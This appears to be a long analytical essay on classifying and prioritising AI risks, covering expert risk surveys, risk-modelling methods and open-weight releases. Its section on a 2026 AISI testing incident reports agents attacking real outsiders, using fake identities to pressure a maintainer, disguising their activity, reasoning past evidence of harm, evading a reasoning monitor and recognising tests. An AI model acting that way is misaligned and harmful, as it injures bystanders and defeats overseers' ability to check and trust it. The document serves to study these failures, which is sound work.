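Some writers on structural risk have come to the simpler view that failures come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often from all three. One could call a case misuse if it comes mostly from malice, an accident if mostly from incompetence, and structural if mostly from incentives, but nobody has defined "mostly". It is hard to see how anyone could tell whether incentives were 40% or 60% of the cause of the Uber crash. The answer would hardly matter, since both the disabled brake and the pressure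 on the engineers needed attention.

### Getting what you measure

A related dispute on the AI Alignment Forum concerns a boundary within misalignment. In *What Failure Looks Like*, Paul Christiano described a gradual failure under the heading "you get what you measure". It is easier to train AI on things people can measure than on what they really want. A company can count clicks, for example, but can't easily tell whether its users are better off. As AI systems improve and run more of the economy, they push such measures higher, and the gap between the measure and the real goal matters increasingly.

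Those who treat this as a separate threat argue that people might fail to correct it because AI changes too fast, nobody understands what the systems are doing, or society has come to depend on them. Societies depend on fossil fuels in this way, even though fuel has no aims.

A critic replied that dependence explains why people would keep using AI, but not why they would keep using *faulty* AI. YouTube, for example, first had its recommendation algorithm maximise clicks, then modified it to learn from human feedback. The failure could become an existential catastrophe only if something prevented people from finding and repairing the faults, and the critic saw no plausible candidate except AI that seeks power. "You get what you measure" would then be one form of the threat from power-seeking AI, and a map that listed them separately would count some cases twice. Another participant agreed,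 and added that poor measures might also stop people from using AI to improve government, which would be a missed opportunity rather than a catastrophe.

The main disagreement is over whether dependence alone can make a failure permanent. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that it can, because people whose work and votes no longer matter have lost the means to demand repairs, even if no AI resists them. If so, preventing AI from seeking power isn't enough, and governments also need to protect human influence. If the critic is right, preventing power-seeking would remove the existential risk from both threats.

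### An attack during a safety test

These arguments mostly concern hypothetical cases. A real case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated computer networks it uses to test AI agents' hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents based on seven models made 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge. In ten of these, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations outside the test. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had made 43 attempts.

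In the most serious case, which Christiano later cited to support his warning about takeover, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

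Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, which was standard in its hacking tests at the time, so they had not escaped from anything. The safeguards that normally block hacking were off because AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do. In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also attacked outsiders in attempts without this mistake. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. This is close to Krueger's picture of a known danger, except that nobody at the institute had expected an agent to target real people.

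During the attack, Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested how much this affected its actions. They replayed the situation without internet access and edited the summary of past work that the model relied on, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules of the exercise. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

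The researchers interpret this as "motivated reasoning", in which the model tends to reach conclusions that let it continue its task. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was artificial, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers suspect that training may have favoured models that reason this way because it helps them complete tasks. If so, the case is also a small example of getting what you measure, since task completion is easier to score than respect for bystanders.

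In 100 other simulated challenges, six of the eight models tried at least occasionally to deliver malicious code to outsiders. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%.

### One event under several labels

In the older scheme that Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised, this event is an accident. Bengio and colleagues would count it as a malfunction, and in the map by stage it would be a failure of training. It fits two of the categories used by Hendrycks and colleagues, organisational risks and rogue AIs.

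In Google DeepMind's scheme, whether this case is a mistake or misalignment depends on what Mythos 5 knew. If it really took the maintainer for a fictional character, it made a mistake. But Shah and colleagues count harm as misalignment when its causes lie in the system or its training and the system could in principle have predicted the harm. Mythos 5 could predict the harm when asked about it, so misalignment fits better.

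The attack doesn't count as structural risk if the term covers only harm that no single person or organisation could have prevented, because AISI could have switched off the internet access. But AISI says its settings were common practice, and Järviniemi and colleagues list similar incidents with models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. More caution at AISI would have prevented this attack but would not have changed the wider pattern.

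| Label | What it draws attention to | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The testers asked for hacking and had switched off the filters against it | Limit when and where anyone may switch off the filters |
| Mistake | The instructions were unclear, and the task sometimes seemed impossible | Check that tasks are solvable, and state what is off limits |
| Misalignment | The model argued its way past evidence of harm | Change the training, and test models for motivated reasoning |
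| Organisational failure | Internet access was open, and nobody monitored the test as it ran | Restrict access, and monitor tests live |
| Structural risk | Testers elsewhere used similar settings | Agree on common standards, and share reports of incidents |

AISI is acting on more than one row. It is tightening network controls, introducing live monitoring and checking its tasks more carefully. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes secure test environments as essential whether or not models behave as expected, and treats alignment as something to investigate as well.

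The choice of label can still affect what people do. Anthropic had similar incidents in its own tests, in which a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the internet and they attacked real systems. In July 2026 the company said that three of these incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe its targets were simulated. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, after studying the transcripts more closely, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. The events had not changed, but under the original label the company would have had much less reason to examine its training.

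These incidents also support the distinction between mistakes and misalignment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When researchers replayed the case with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Stronger evidence that its environment was real hardly changed Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. Clearer instructions would therefore have helped considerably with Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 seems to need different training.

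### Why overlapping categories can still be useful

A commenter on Krueger's post defended the usual categories by comparing AI to guns. Mistaking a real gun for a prop on a film set calls for better safety rules, school shootings call for laws and security, and wars call for better international relations. All of these have complicated causes, but the categories still help people find different remedies. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike guns, and that he couldn't recall any writing in which he had found the distinction between accident and misuse helpful. His main objection, though, was to treating accident and misuse as the only two options, and Byrnes agreed on that point.

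Overlap between categories does little harm when the purpose is to find remedies, because an event that belongs in three categories gets three sets of remedies. Google DeepMind's researchers defend their four areas in roughly this way. Overlap causes more trouble in surveys that rank risks, such as the one by Saeri and colleagues.

Combining the categories could also hide an alignment problem. In AISI's simulated challenges, when Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Claude Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. Someone who counted only completed attacks could mistake good security for good alignment and be unprepared for attacks once the obstacles were gone.

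### How to test whether the categories are separate

Much of this disagreement can be tested by measuring whether work to reduce misuse also reduces misalignment, and vice versa. It should if Ngo is right, but it should have little effect if the two are separate problems.

In an invented example, a new filter cuts successful attacks by malicious users from 20 to 5 per 1,000 attempts. If it also cuts attacks that agents begin on their own from 8 to 2, both rates fall by 75%, and the distinction between misuse and misalignment doesn't matter for this filter. If the agents' own attacks fall only from 8 to 7, developers need another safeguard against misalignment.

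Anthropic has run a small test of this kind on its three main incidents. The filters it built to stop people from using its public model Claude Fable 5 for hacking would have blocked all three. Filters against dangerous autonomous actions would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would also have caught only two. The monitor would have missed the attack by Mythos 5 because it judged from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody could be harmed.

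A safeguard against misuse thus worked better against misalignment than one designed for misalignment, which supports Ngo. However, there were only three incidents, and all were cyberattacks. A filter can detect a cyberattack regardless of who wants it, but it would probably miss a misaligned AI that gained influence through ordinary business decisions. Isolating the test environment would also have prevented all three incidents, but companies can't isolate the AI systems they sell.

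Researchers could also test the opposite direction, whether reducing misalignment reduces misuse. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. A follow-up study could check whether models trained this way also help criminals less often. They may not, because Narayanan and Kapoor's fraudster could still fool a model that weighs evidence fairly.

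Even within one category, progress is hard to measure. Newer Claude models did far better in AISI's challenges. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 0.3% of attempts, and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

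No single AI company can run the experiment for structural risk, because the cause lies in the relations between companies. The nearest equivalent would be to track incidents after a group of companies adopts common rules for testing. If incidents also became rarer at companies that hadn't changed how they train their models, that would be evidence that the structure had been part of the cause.

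## Whether kinds of risk can be compared by probability and severity

Knowing which safeguards reduce several risks at once doesn't settle which risk deserves the most money. The usual rule ranks risks by impact weighted by likelihood. That identifies the largest risk, but the best use of the next dollar also depends on how much of the risk it would remove:

benefit of an effort = probability × severity × share of the risk it removes.

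In an invented example, risk A has a 20% chance of killing a million people and risk B has a 5% chance, so the expected deaths are 200,000 and 50,000. Spending $1 billion could reduce expected deaths from A by 5%, saving 10,000 lives in expectation, or from B by 40%, saving 20,000. The money should go to B, even though A's expected deaths are four times as high. Once the cheap measures against B run out, A may become the better choice.

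### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues' survey, published in June 2026, is the most detailed attempt to quantify many kinds of AI risk at once. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Sharing reasons helps experts who disagree only because they read a definition differently, and anonymity means nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in person. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025. The study included 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round.

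Each expert rated only those of the 24 risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. The catastrophic level started at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a comparable intangible harm. The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are, adding no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

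Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations | Proportional drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% | 44% |
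| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% | 58% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% | Not known exactly |

The intervals overlap so much that another panel of similar experts could easily have ranked the top four differently. They measure only how much the average might change with a different sample of experts. If most people in the field share a mistaken assumption, an interval can be narrow and still exclude the true value.

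The experts also rated who is exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and considered information, finance and national security the most exposed sectors. They held the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the results, argues that voluntary action by developers won't be enough, because a company that slows down to improve safety bears the losses while everyone shares the benefit. It adds that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is about 2% a year, so the conclusion would hold even if the experts had overestimated the risk several times over.

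### How mitigation changes the order

Competitive dynamics, the survey's name for an AI race, falls furthest. Under business as usual it is close to power centralisation, but with mitigations it drops to 7%, below misalignment at 9%. Five risks are then above 10%, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), which are not in the table. An AI race is therefore a greater concern than these two risks if nothing new is done, but a smaller one once sensible measures are in place.

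Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the drop as the missing third factor in the priority rule, the share of the risk that an effort removes. Experts may believe that mitigations work better against the risks that fell most, or know that mitigation is already under way. But a risk that starts at 21% also has more room to fall than one that starts at 11%.

Comparing percentage drops partly corrects for the fact that risks that start higher have more room to fall. Even by this measure, competitive dynamics falls further than power centralisation, by more than half compared with less than 40%, which suggests that the experts think concentrated power is harder to undo. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

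The large drop for competitive dynamics may be an artefact of the question. A race is dangerous because no company or country wants to be the only one to slow down. A scenario in which organisations and governments all make sensible efforts assumes that much of this problem has already been solved. The study also kept its description of the mitigations deliberately brief, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a few audits. Nobody estimated what the measures would cost, so the study can't show how much risk a given budget would remove. Saeri and colleagues say that they did not assess tractability.

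### Why concern and severity give different lists

All the experts, whatever their specialism, also chose up to three risks that concerned them most.

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had each picked three risks at random, about 12.5% of them would have picked any given risk. Even the most common worry was chosen by only slightly more than a quarter of them, about twice the random rate. Competitive dynamics and false information are missing from this list, although both are in the top five for severity. Overreliance on AI ranks eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may be more vivid to people outside the speciality, or that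 experts care about things the severity scale measures badly.

The severity average is also flawed because it treats the five levels as equal steps from 1 to 5, when each step can multiply the harm many times. Suppose one risk is certain to do "substantial" harm (level 3), which for deaths means between 1 and 99, and another is equally likely to do negligible harm (level 1) or catastrophic harm (level 5). Both average 3, but the second causes at least 500,000 deaths in expectation. In the survey, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tie at 3.49, although their chances of catastrophe differ by about five percentage points. Misalignment had a higher chance of catastrophe under business as usual (about 17%) than false information, but false information ranked in the top five for average severity and misalignment did not.

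### What the percentages leave out

Adding the 24 probabilities together does not give the overall chance of catastrophe, which depends on how the risks are correlated. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if they were independent (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but only 10% if all 18 happened together or not at all. The experts did not estimate this joint probability, and Saeri and colleagues expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated.

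One reason is that the categories overlap. Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat a rival, and terrorists use it to start a pandemic. This belongs under weapons, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and perhaps governance failure, and experts on each could reasonably include it in their estimates. Yet the survey's supplement describes the 24 categories as designed to be mutually exclusive. Competition is also a cause of several other risks on the list, so its 16.6% can't be weighed against theirs as if it measured a separate danger.

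The thresholds for different kinds of harm are not equivalent either. Treating a million deaths and $100 billion in damage as equally severe values a life at $100,000, whereas US government agencies commonly use more than $10 million. The researchers had first set the financial threshold at $10 billion and raised it because some existing risks already do that much damage each year. The political threshold is much higher. An authoritarian takeover that breaks a country's democratic institutions counts only as "severe", and catastrophe requires a global democratic collapse or an authoritarian regime that nobody can remove. Saeri and colleagues accept that such a regime might be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths than to one million. A coup in one large country could therefore be a disaster for hundreds of millions of people and still not count as a catastrophe, while a series of cyberattacks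 that did $100 billion in damage would.

The top severity level has no upper limit. A million deaths and human extinction both count as catastrophic, so two risks with the same 12% chance of catastrophe may differ enormously in expected harm. The survey had no question about how much of each 12% represents the most extreme outcomes, which anyone who cares mainly about existential risk would want to know.

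Different people also rated different risks. Thirty-four claimed expertise in environmental harm and 120 in dangerous capabilities. People who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it, so differences in the ranking may partly reflect differences between the groups of specialists. Those who took part may also be more worried than their colleagues. A fifth of the 826 people the team invited directly or through other participants completed the survey, and others volunteered.

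An average can also hide disagreement among experts. On misalignment, some experts wrote that AI systems have no goals of their own, while others expected deceptive systems capable of sustained attacks on infrastructure. If half of a panel estimated 2% and the other half 32%, the average would be 17%, which is not close to either estimate.

### Much lower numbers for much larger disasters

Estimates from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament look reassuring by comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. Participants made forecasts alone and in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so on such questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting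 each other's answers.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2025–2030 | 21.5% |
| Superforecasters | About 800 million deaths from AI | By 2030 | 0.01% |
| Superforecasters | About 800 million deaths from AI | By 2100 | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters | Human extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
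| AI experts in the tournament | Human extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% |

The first two rows differ by a factor of more than 2,000, but they describe very different events. The tournament set its death threshold for catastrophe about 800 times higher and didn't count financial damage alone. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would be a catastrophe only in the first row. The two groups also answered three years apart, and the tournament ended a month before ChatGPT was released.

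The AI experts and the superforecasters answered the same question about extinction, but their estimates differ by a factor of eight, so definitions don't fully explain the disagreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. A Delphi study also relies on participants exchanging reasons, which may clear up misunderstandings without settling this kind of disagreement.

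The tournament also shows that the ranking of two risks can depend on the severity threshold. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Neither threshold covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose their influence, so these figures are of little use for assessing gradual disempowerment or a lasting dictatorship.

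Participants also divided imaginary budgets among the risks, and their answers illustrate the third factor in the priority rule. Asked where an extra $10,000 should go, both groups gave AI the largest share. But when superforecasters divided $50 billion at the end of the tournament, assuming nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks, they gave nuclear weapons the most. They may have thought AI was the smaller problem in total but more neglected, so a little extra money would achieve more.

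### Whose estimates deserve more trust

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. An AI system did so in July of that year. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

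This weakens the low estimates of AI risk, which were partly based on an expectation of slow progress. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates of the probability of extinction when asked to suppose that transformative AI would arrive by 2070. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as clean energy. People who did well on the short-term questions were no more likely to hold one view of long-term risk than another, so short-term accuracy has so far been little help in identifying who is right about extinction.

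The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war as well. Part of any estimate therefore seems to reflect the person's general optimism or pessimism. This matters less for comparisons when the same person ranks several risks, because it affects all of their estimates. It is a bigger problem in the Delphi study, where a different group judged each risk.

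The form of the question can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds, a 750,000-fold difference. The examples shown also differed, so the format may not be the only cause. Experts who have already thought about the subject are probably less easily swayed, but nobody has measured by how much. The Delphi panel had to divide 100 points among five boxes, which makes a chance of 1 in 10,000 awkward to express and may have inflated the smallest probabilities.

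### Asking only about shares

An older survey avoided the question of overall size. In August 2020 its organisers wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the one that had happened:

- a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world
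- several AIs that training has accidentally made eager for influence take it from humanity
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about
- AI makes a war between humans possible or much worse
- people deliberately misuse AI outside such a war
- something else happens

The scenarios were defined so that they didn't overlap. The third, for example, excluded any case that fitted the first two. Each person's answers therefore divided a single total among the scenarios without counting anything twice, which isn't possible with the Delphi categories.

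The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, but few researchers thought the scenarios were equally likely. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave 70% or more, and 89% of the researchers gave 10% or less to at least two of the options. For the single hostile AI, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. The researchers also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain).

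"Something else" had the highest median, at 20%, so these specialists thought the unlisted scenarios together were more likely than any single listed one. Most of the other scenarios that respondents described had never appeared in public. Ranking only the risks already on a list could therefore leave out a substantial part of the risk.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest because its respondents answered before anyone had seen today's AI agents at work. Even then, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the scenario of a single hostile AI since entering the field. The survey also reports each scenario as a share of the total danger, so a 12% share means a 0.12% risk to someone who puts the total at 1% and a 6% risk to someone who puts it at 50%. Shares can help divide an AI safety budget, but not decide how large it should be or whether some of the money should go to preventing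 nuclear war.

### Why reactor methods transfer poorly

In all these surveys, people judge a whole catastrophe at once. Engineers usually prefer to break a disaster into parts they can measure. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study combined fault trees with event trees, which work forwards from a fault. Suppose a cooling pipe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting in a given year, the emergency pump then fails 1 time in 100, and the containment building then fails 1 time in 10. The chance of a release by this route is 1 in a million per year.

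Engineers can estimate how likely a reactor is to fail because they know what it is made of, can list most of the ways it might fail, and have records of how often similar pumps break down. Jackson and colleagues explain why AI differs. A general-purpose system can do so many things in so many settings that nobody can list its failures in advance. Its mistakes may look like correct answers, and people can't easily see how it reached them. Its abilities may also change with the next release, so last year's failure rate may no longer apply.

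Unlike failing equipment in a nuclear plant, the people involved also adapt. A hacker whose first attack fails will look for another way in, and defenders will change their systems in response. Jackson and colleagues therefore want models that cover the attackers, targets and defences as well as the AI. They compare two ways of building such a model, and members of their own team helped develop both.

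### Estimating a scenario step by step

The scenario-based method starts with a particular kind of attacker, target and means of attack. A hypothetical scenario might involve criminals who steal a company's data and demand a ransom. Analysts estimate how often such attacks begin, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much harm a successful attack does. They base the starting figures on past attacks and then ask how AI would change each figure.

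| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 200 |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then finding valuable data | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then collecting a ransom | 10% | 10% |
| Loss per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $108 million |

Without AI, 1,000 attempts with a 1% chance of success lead to 10 successful attacks. With AI, 3,000 attempts with a 1.8% chance lead to 54. The number of attempts triples while the success rate less than doubles, so a test of how well the AI hacks would miss most of the increase. The table also shows where to intervene. If the police made ransoms half as easy to collect, the yearly loss with AI would fall to $54 million however good the hacking became.

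Analysts replace each figure with a range and run a simulation thousands of times, drawing different values from the ranges each time. To connect the risk model to real AI systems, they ask experts how a given score on a hacking test would change each probability. This is the least reliable step, because a test can show that an AI system has an ability but not how often criminals would use it successfully.

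### Tracing dependence with a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect. It is useful when one cause affects several steps. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new AI model is very good at hacking. If it is, attackers have a 60% chance of breaking into a power company and a 50% chance of then escaping detection. If it isn't, the chances are 20% and 10%. The probability of an undetected break-in is

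0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 10.4%.

Averaging each step's probability separately gives 32% for breaking in and 22% for escaping detection, which multiply to only 7%. This is too low because a model that helps with one step probably helps with the other, so the steps tend to succeed together.

The network can also take in new evidence. Suppose very good models pass a certain test 90% of the time and other models 20% of the time, and the new model passes. The chance that it is very good rises from 30% to

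(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%,

and the chance of an undetected break-in rises to about 20%. If a regulator had decided beforehand to stop a release at 15%, this result would trigger the rule. Jackson and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to set such thresholds, whereas the scenario-based method is better at estimating damage and finding the step where a defence would help most.

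A basic network can't show attackers and defenders responding to each other, because its arrows can't form a loop. Its tables also grow quickly. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations, and experts would have to guess most of them. Participants in the workshop behind the paper doubted that more detail is worthwhile when the data are this poor, because the detail can make a guess look precise.

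### Comparing models of different risks

The participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several models instead of one. Weather forecasters already combine models. Two models might give very different estimates of the yearly damage from cyberattacks and still both predict that measure A would help more than measure B, which is enough for many decisions.

Agreement about order is less helpful when comparing different kinds of risk. Most models underestimate the total risk because they cover only some of the routes to harm, and the size of the underestimate may vary widely. Suppose one model covers 80% of the danger from cyberattacks, another covers 20% of the danger from loss of control, and both give 4%. The true figures would be 5% and 20%. A ranking based on such models would place the risks that researchers understand best too high. This is a concern in practice because cybersecurity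 has a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, MITRE ATT&CK, from which modellers can build scenarios, while Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control.

### What validation would require

Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against past cases, as an insurer can check a flood model against decades of floods, because the catastrophes haven't happened and the model is meant to help prevent them. Records of smaller incidents are a poor substitute for now. Databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI played a part, and estimates of damage vary widely between sources. As criminals come to use AI routinely, it will also become harder to tell what they could have done without it.

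Researchers can still test parts of a model. In an uplift study, they give some novices access to an AI system, give others only ordinary tools, and compare how many in each group complete a task. If the ransom model predicted that AI raises the chance of finding valuable data from 20% to 30%, and such a study found a rise to 45%, the expected loss with AI would go up by half, from $108 million to $162 million. Researchers can also vary each input to see how much it affects the result. Errors in inputs that barely affect it do little harm. If the conclusion changes with every plausible input, policymakers shouldn't base a policy on it.

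Jackson and colleagues also want modellers to record every assumption with the evidence for it, and to revise the model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system. They want independent evaluators to check the work, and they report an objection to letting an organisation audit a developer while selling it other services. Some teams have tried using language models in place of scarce human experts. This is cheap and sometimes gives answers similar to the experts', but it is partly circular because the systems supplying the estimates are of the same kind as those being assessed.

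Partial tests suit misuse better than loss of control. To test for misuse, researchers can recruit novices, set them a task and count how many succeed. To learn how often an AI system would act against its operators, they have to observe the system itself. A low rate of misbehaviour is weak evidence of safety if the system identifies the situation as a possible test, as the newer Claude models often did in UK AISI's simulations.

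## Whether reducing one risk raises another, and which risks the rules cover

Even good estimates of each risk would not be enough to set priorities one category at a time. The rule of multiplying probability, severity and the share of a risk that an effort removes counts only the risk the effort is aimed at. If the same effort makes another catastrophe more likely, the sum has to include that too:

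net benefit = expected harm prevented in one category − expected harm added in the others.

Reducing one risk can greatly increase another. Keeping powerful AI away from terrorists may mean leaving it to a few companies and ministries, where a coup is most likely to start.

### Control against distribution

Barak describes this conflict in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* as an axis from control to distribution. People who fear engineered pandemics will want control, such as limiting the best models to trusted users, keeping research secret and restricting models that anyone can download. Those who fear concentrated power will instead want wide access, and openness about how governments and AI companies use AI internally.

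Barak thinks neither extreme would end well, but he leans towards distribution. He accepts narrow restrictions on specific, measurable risks and is wary of broad restrictions on hypothetical ones. This sensibly guards against overreaction, but it favours action on dangers that are easy to measure, and a model that schemes well would produce little to measure until late.

The risk from misuse depends largely on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Barak expects it to help defenders in cybersecurity. Software is insecure partly because companies earn more from new features than from fixing bugs, and partly because a hospital or city hall can't afford staff to install every update. Cheap AI programmers and security agents would ease both problems. He therefore considers equipping defenders at least as urgent as blocking attackers, though he concedes that attackers may adopt new tools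 sooner.

He is less sure about biological weapons. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, he expects openly available models to undermine restrictions eventually, so a chatbot's refusals only "buy time" for governments to strengthen other defences.

Barak worries that a pause in AI development, which looks like a pure case of control, would entrench the leading companies, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that already had the bomb. Inspectors might also need powers so intrusive that they became a danger themselves. But he was pleasantly surprised by *AI 2040 Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that includes full transparency about research and broad diffusion of AI. A government can thus restrict training, for example, while spreading knowledge of what the companies are doing.

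### What happens when a developer releases a model's weights

Publishing a model's weights is the most open way to distribute it. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model and retrain it, including to stop it from refusing requests. The developer can't monitor those copies or take them back.

The clearest risk of making models downloadable is misuse by small groups. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer considering using an American model for something illicit. The officer may as well try if the worst that can happen is a refusal, but trying is much riskier if the company might detect the attempt and expose the whole plan. A downloaded model doesn't carry that risk for the officer, because nobody is monitoring its use.

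How much danger a release adds depends on what people can already download. Suppose the best open model gives a terrorist group a 3% chance of success and a new one would raise it to 4%. An increase of one percentage point may seem tolerable, but five successive releases could each add that much, and every developer could truthfully say that its own model had made little difference.

The effect on misuse by states is less clear. As Ngo argues, a powerful military will have strong AI whatever companies publish. But a poorer government might gain a lot from what they publish, and a repressive one would get a surveillance tool that no supplier could switch off.

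Open weights also help some defenders. A hospital could run a security agent on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone. But Barak's argument for helping defenders is mainly about wide access, and a company can offer that through an online service while watching for abuse. The extra benefit of publishing the weights goes to defenders who can't use such a service or don't trust the company behind it. That benefit is probably smaller for biological defence, which relies more on laboratories, vaccines and protective equipment.

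Monitored access still lets the company control who uses the model, though, and this is the strongest argument for open weights. If a newspaper investigating the government depends on one company's model, the government can pressure the company to cut it off, but it can't recall a model the newspaper has already downloaded. Equal access to a model doesn't mean equal power, however, since the newspaper may run ten copies while a ministry runs a million. Developers may also publish only their older models and keep the best for themselves.

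The effect of open release on loss of control is the hardest to judge. If a released model turns out to be misaligned, its developer can't correct the copies, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. But outside researchers can examine published weights for hidden loyalties or other faults that a company has missed or concealed. Barak similarly argues that failures are more likely to go unnoticed when a model is kept inside a laboratory or an intelligence agency than when millions of people use it.

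| What open weights affect | Likely effect | What people can dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by small groups | More risk | The size, which depends on what is already available |
| Misuse by states | Little change for the strongest states, more risk from others | Both the size and how many states would gain |
| Defence | Stronger in cybersecurity, less clear in biology | Whether attackers benefit first, and whether monitored access would do as well |
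| Concentration of power | Less risk | The size, because computing power stays unequal |
| Loss of control | More risk from copies nobody can recall, less from faults that outsiders find | Even the direction |

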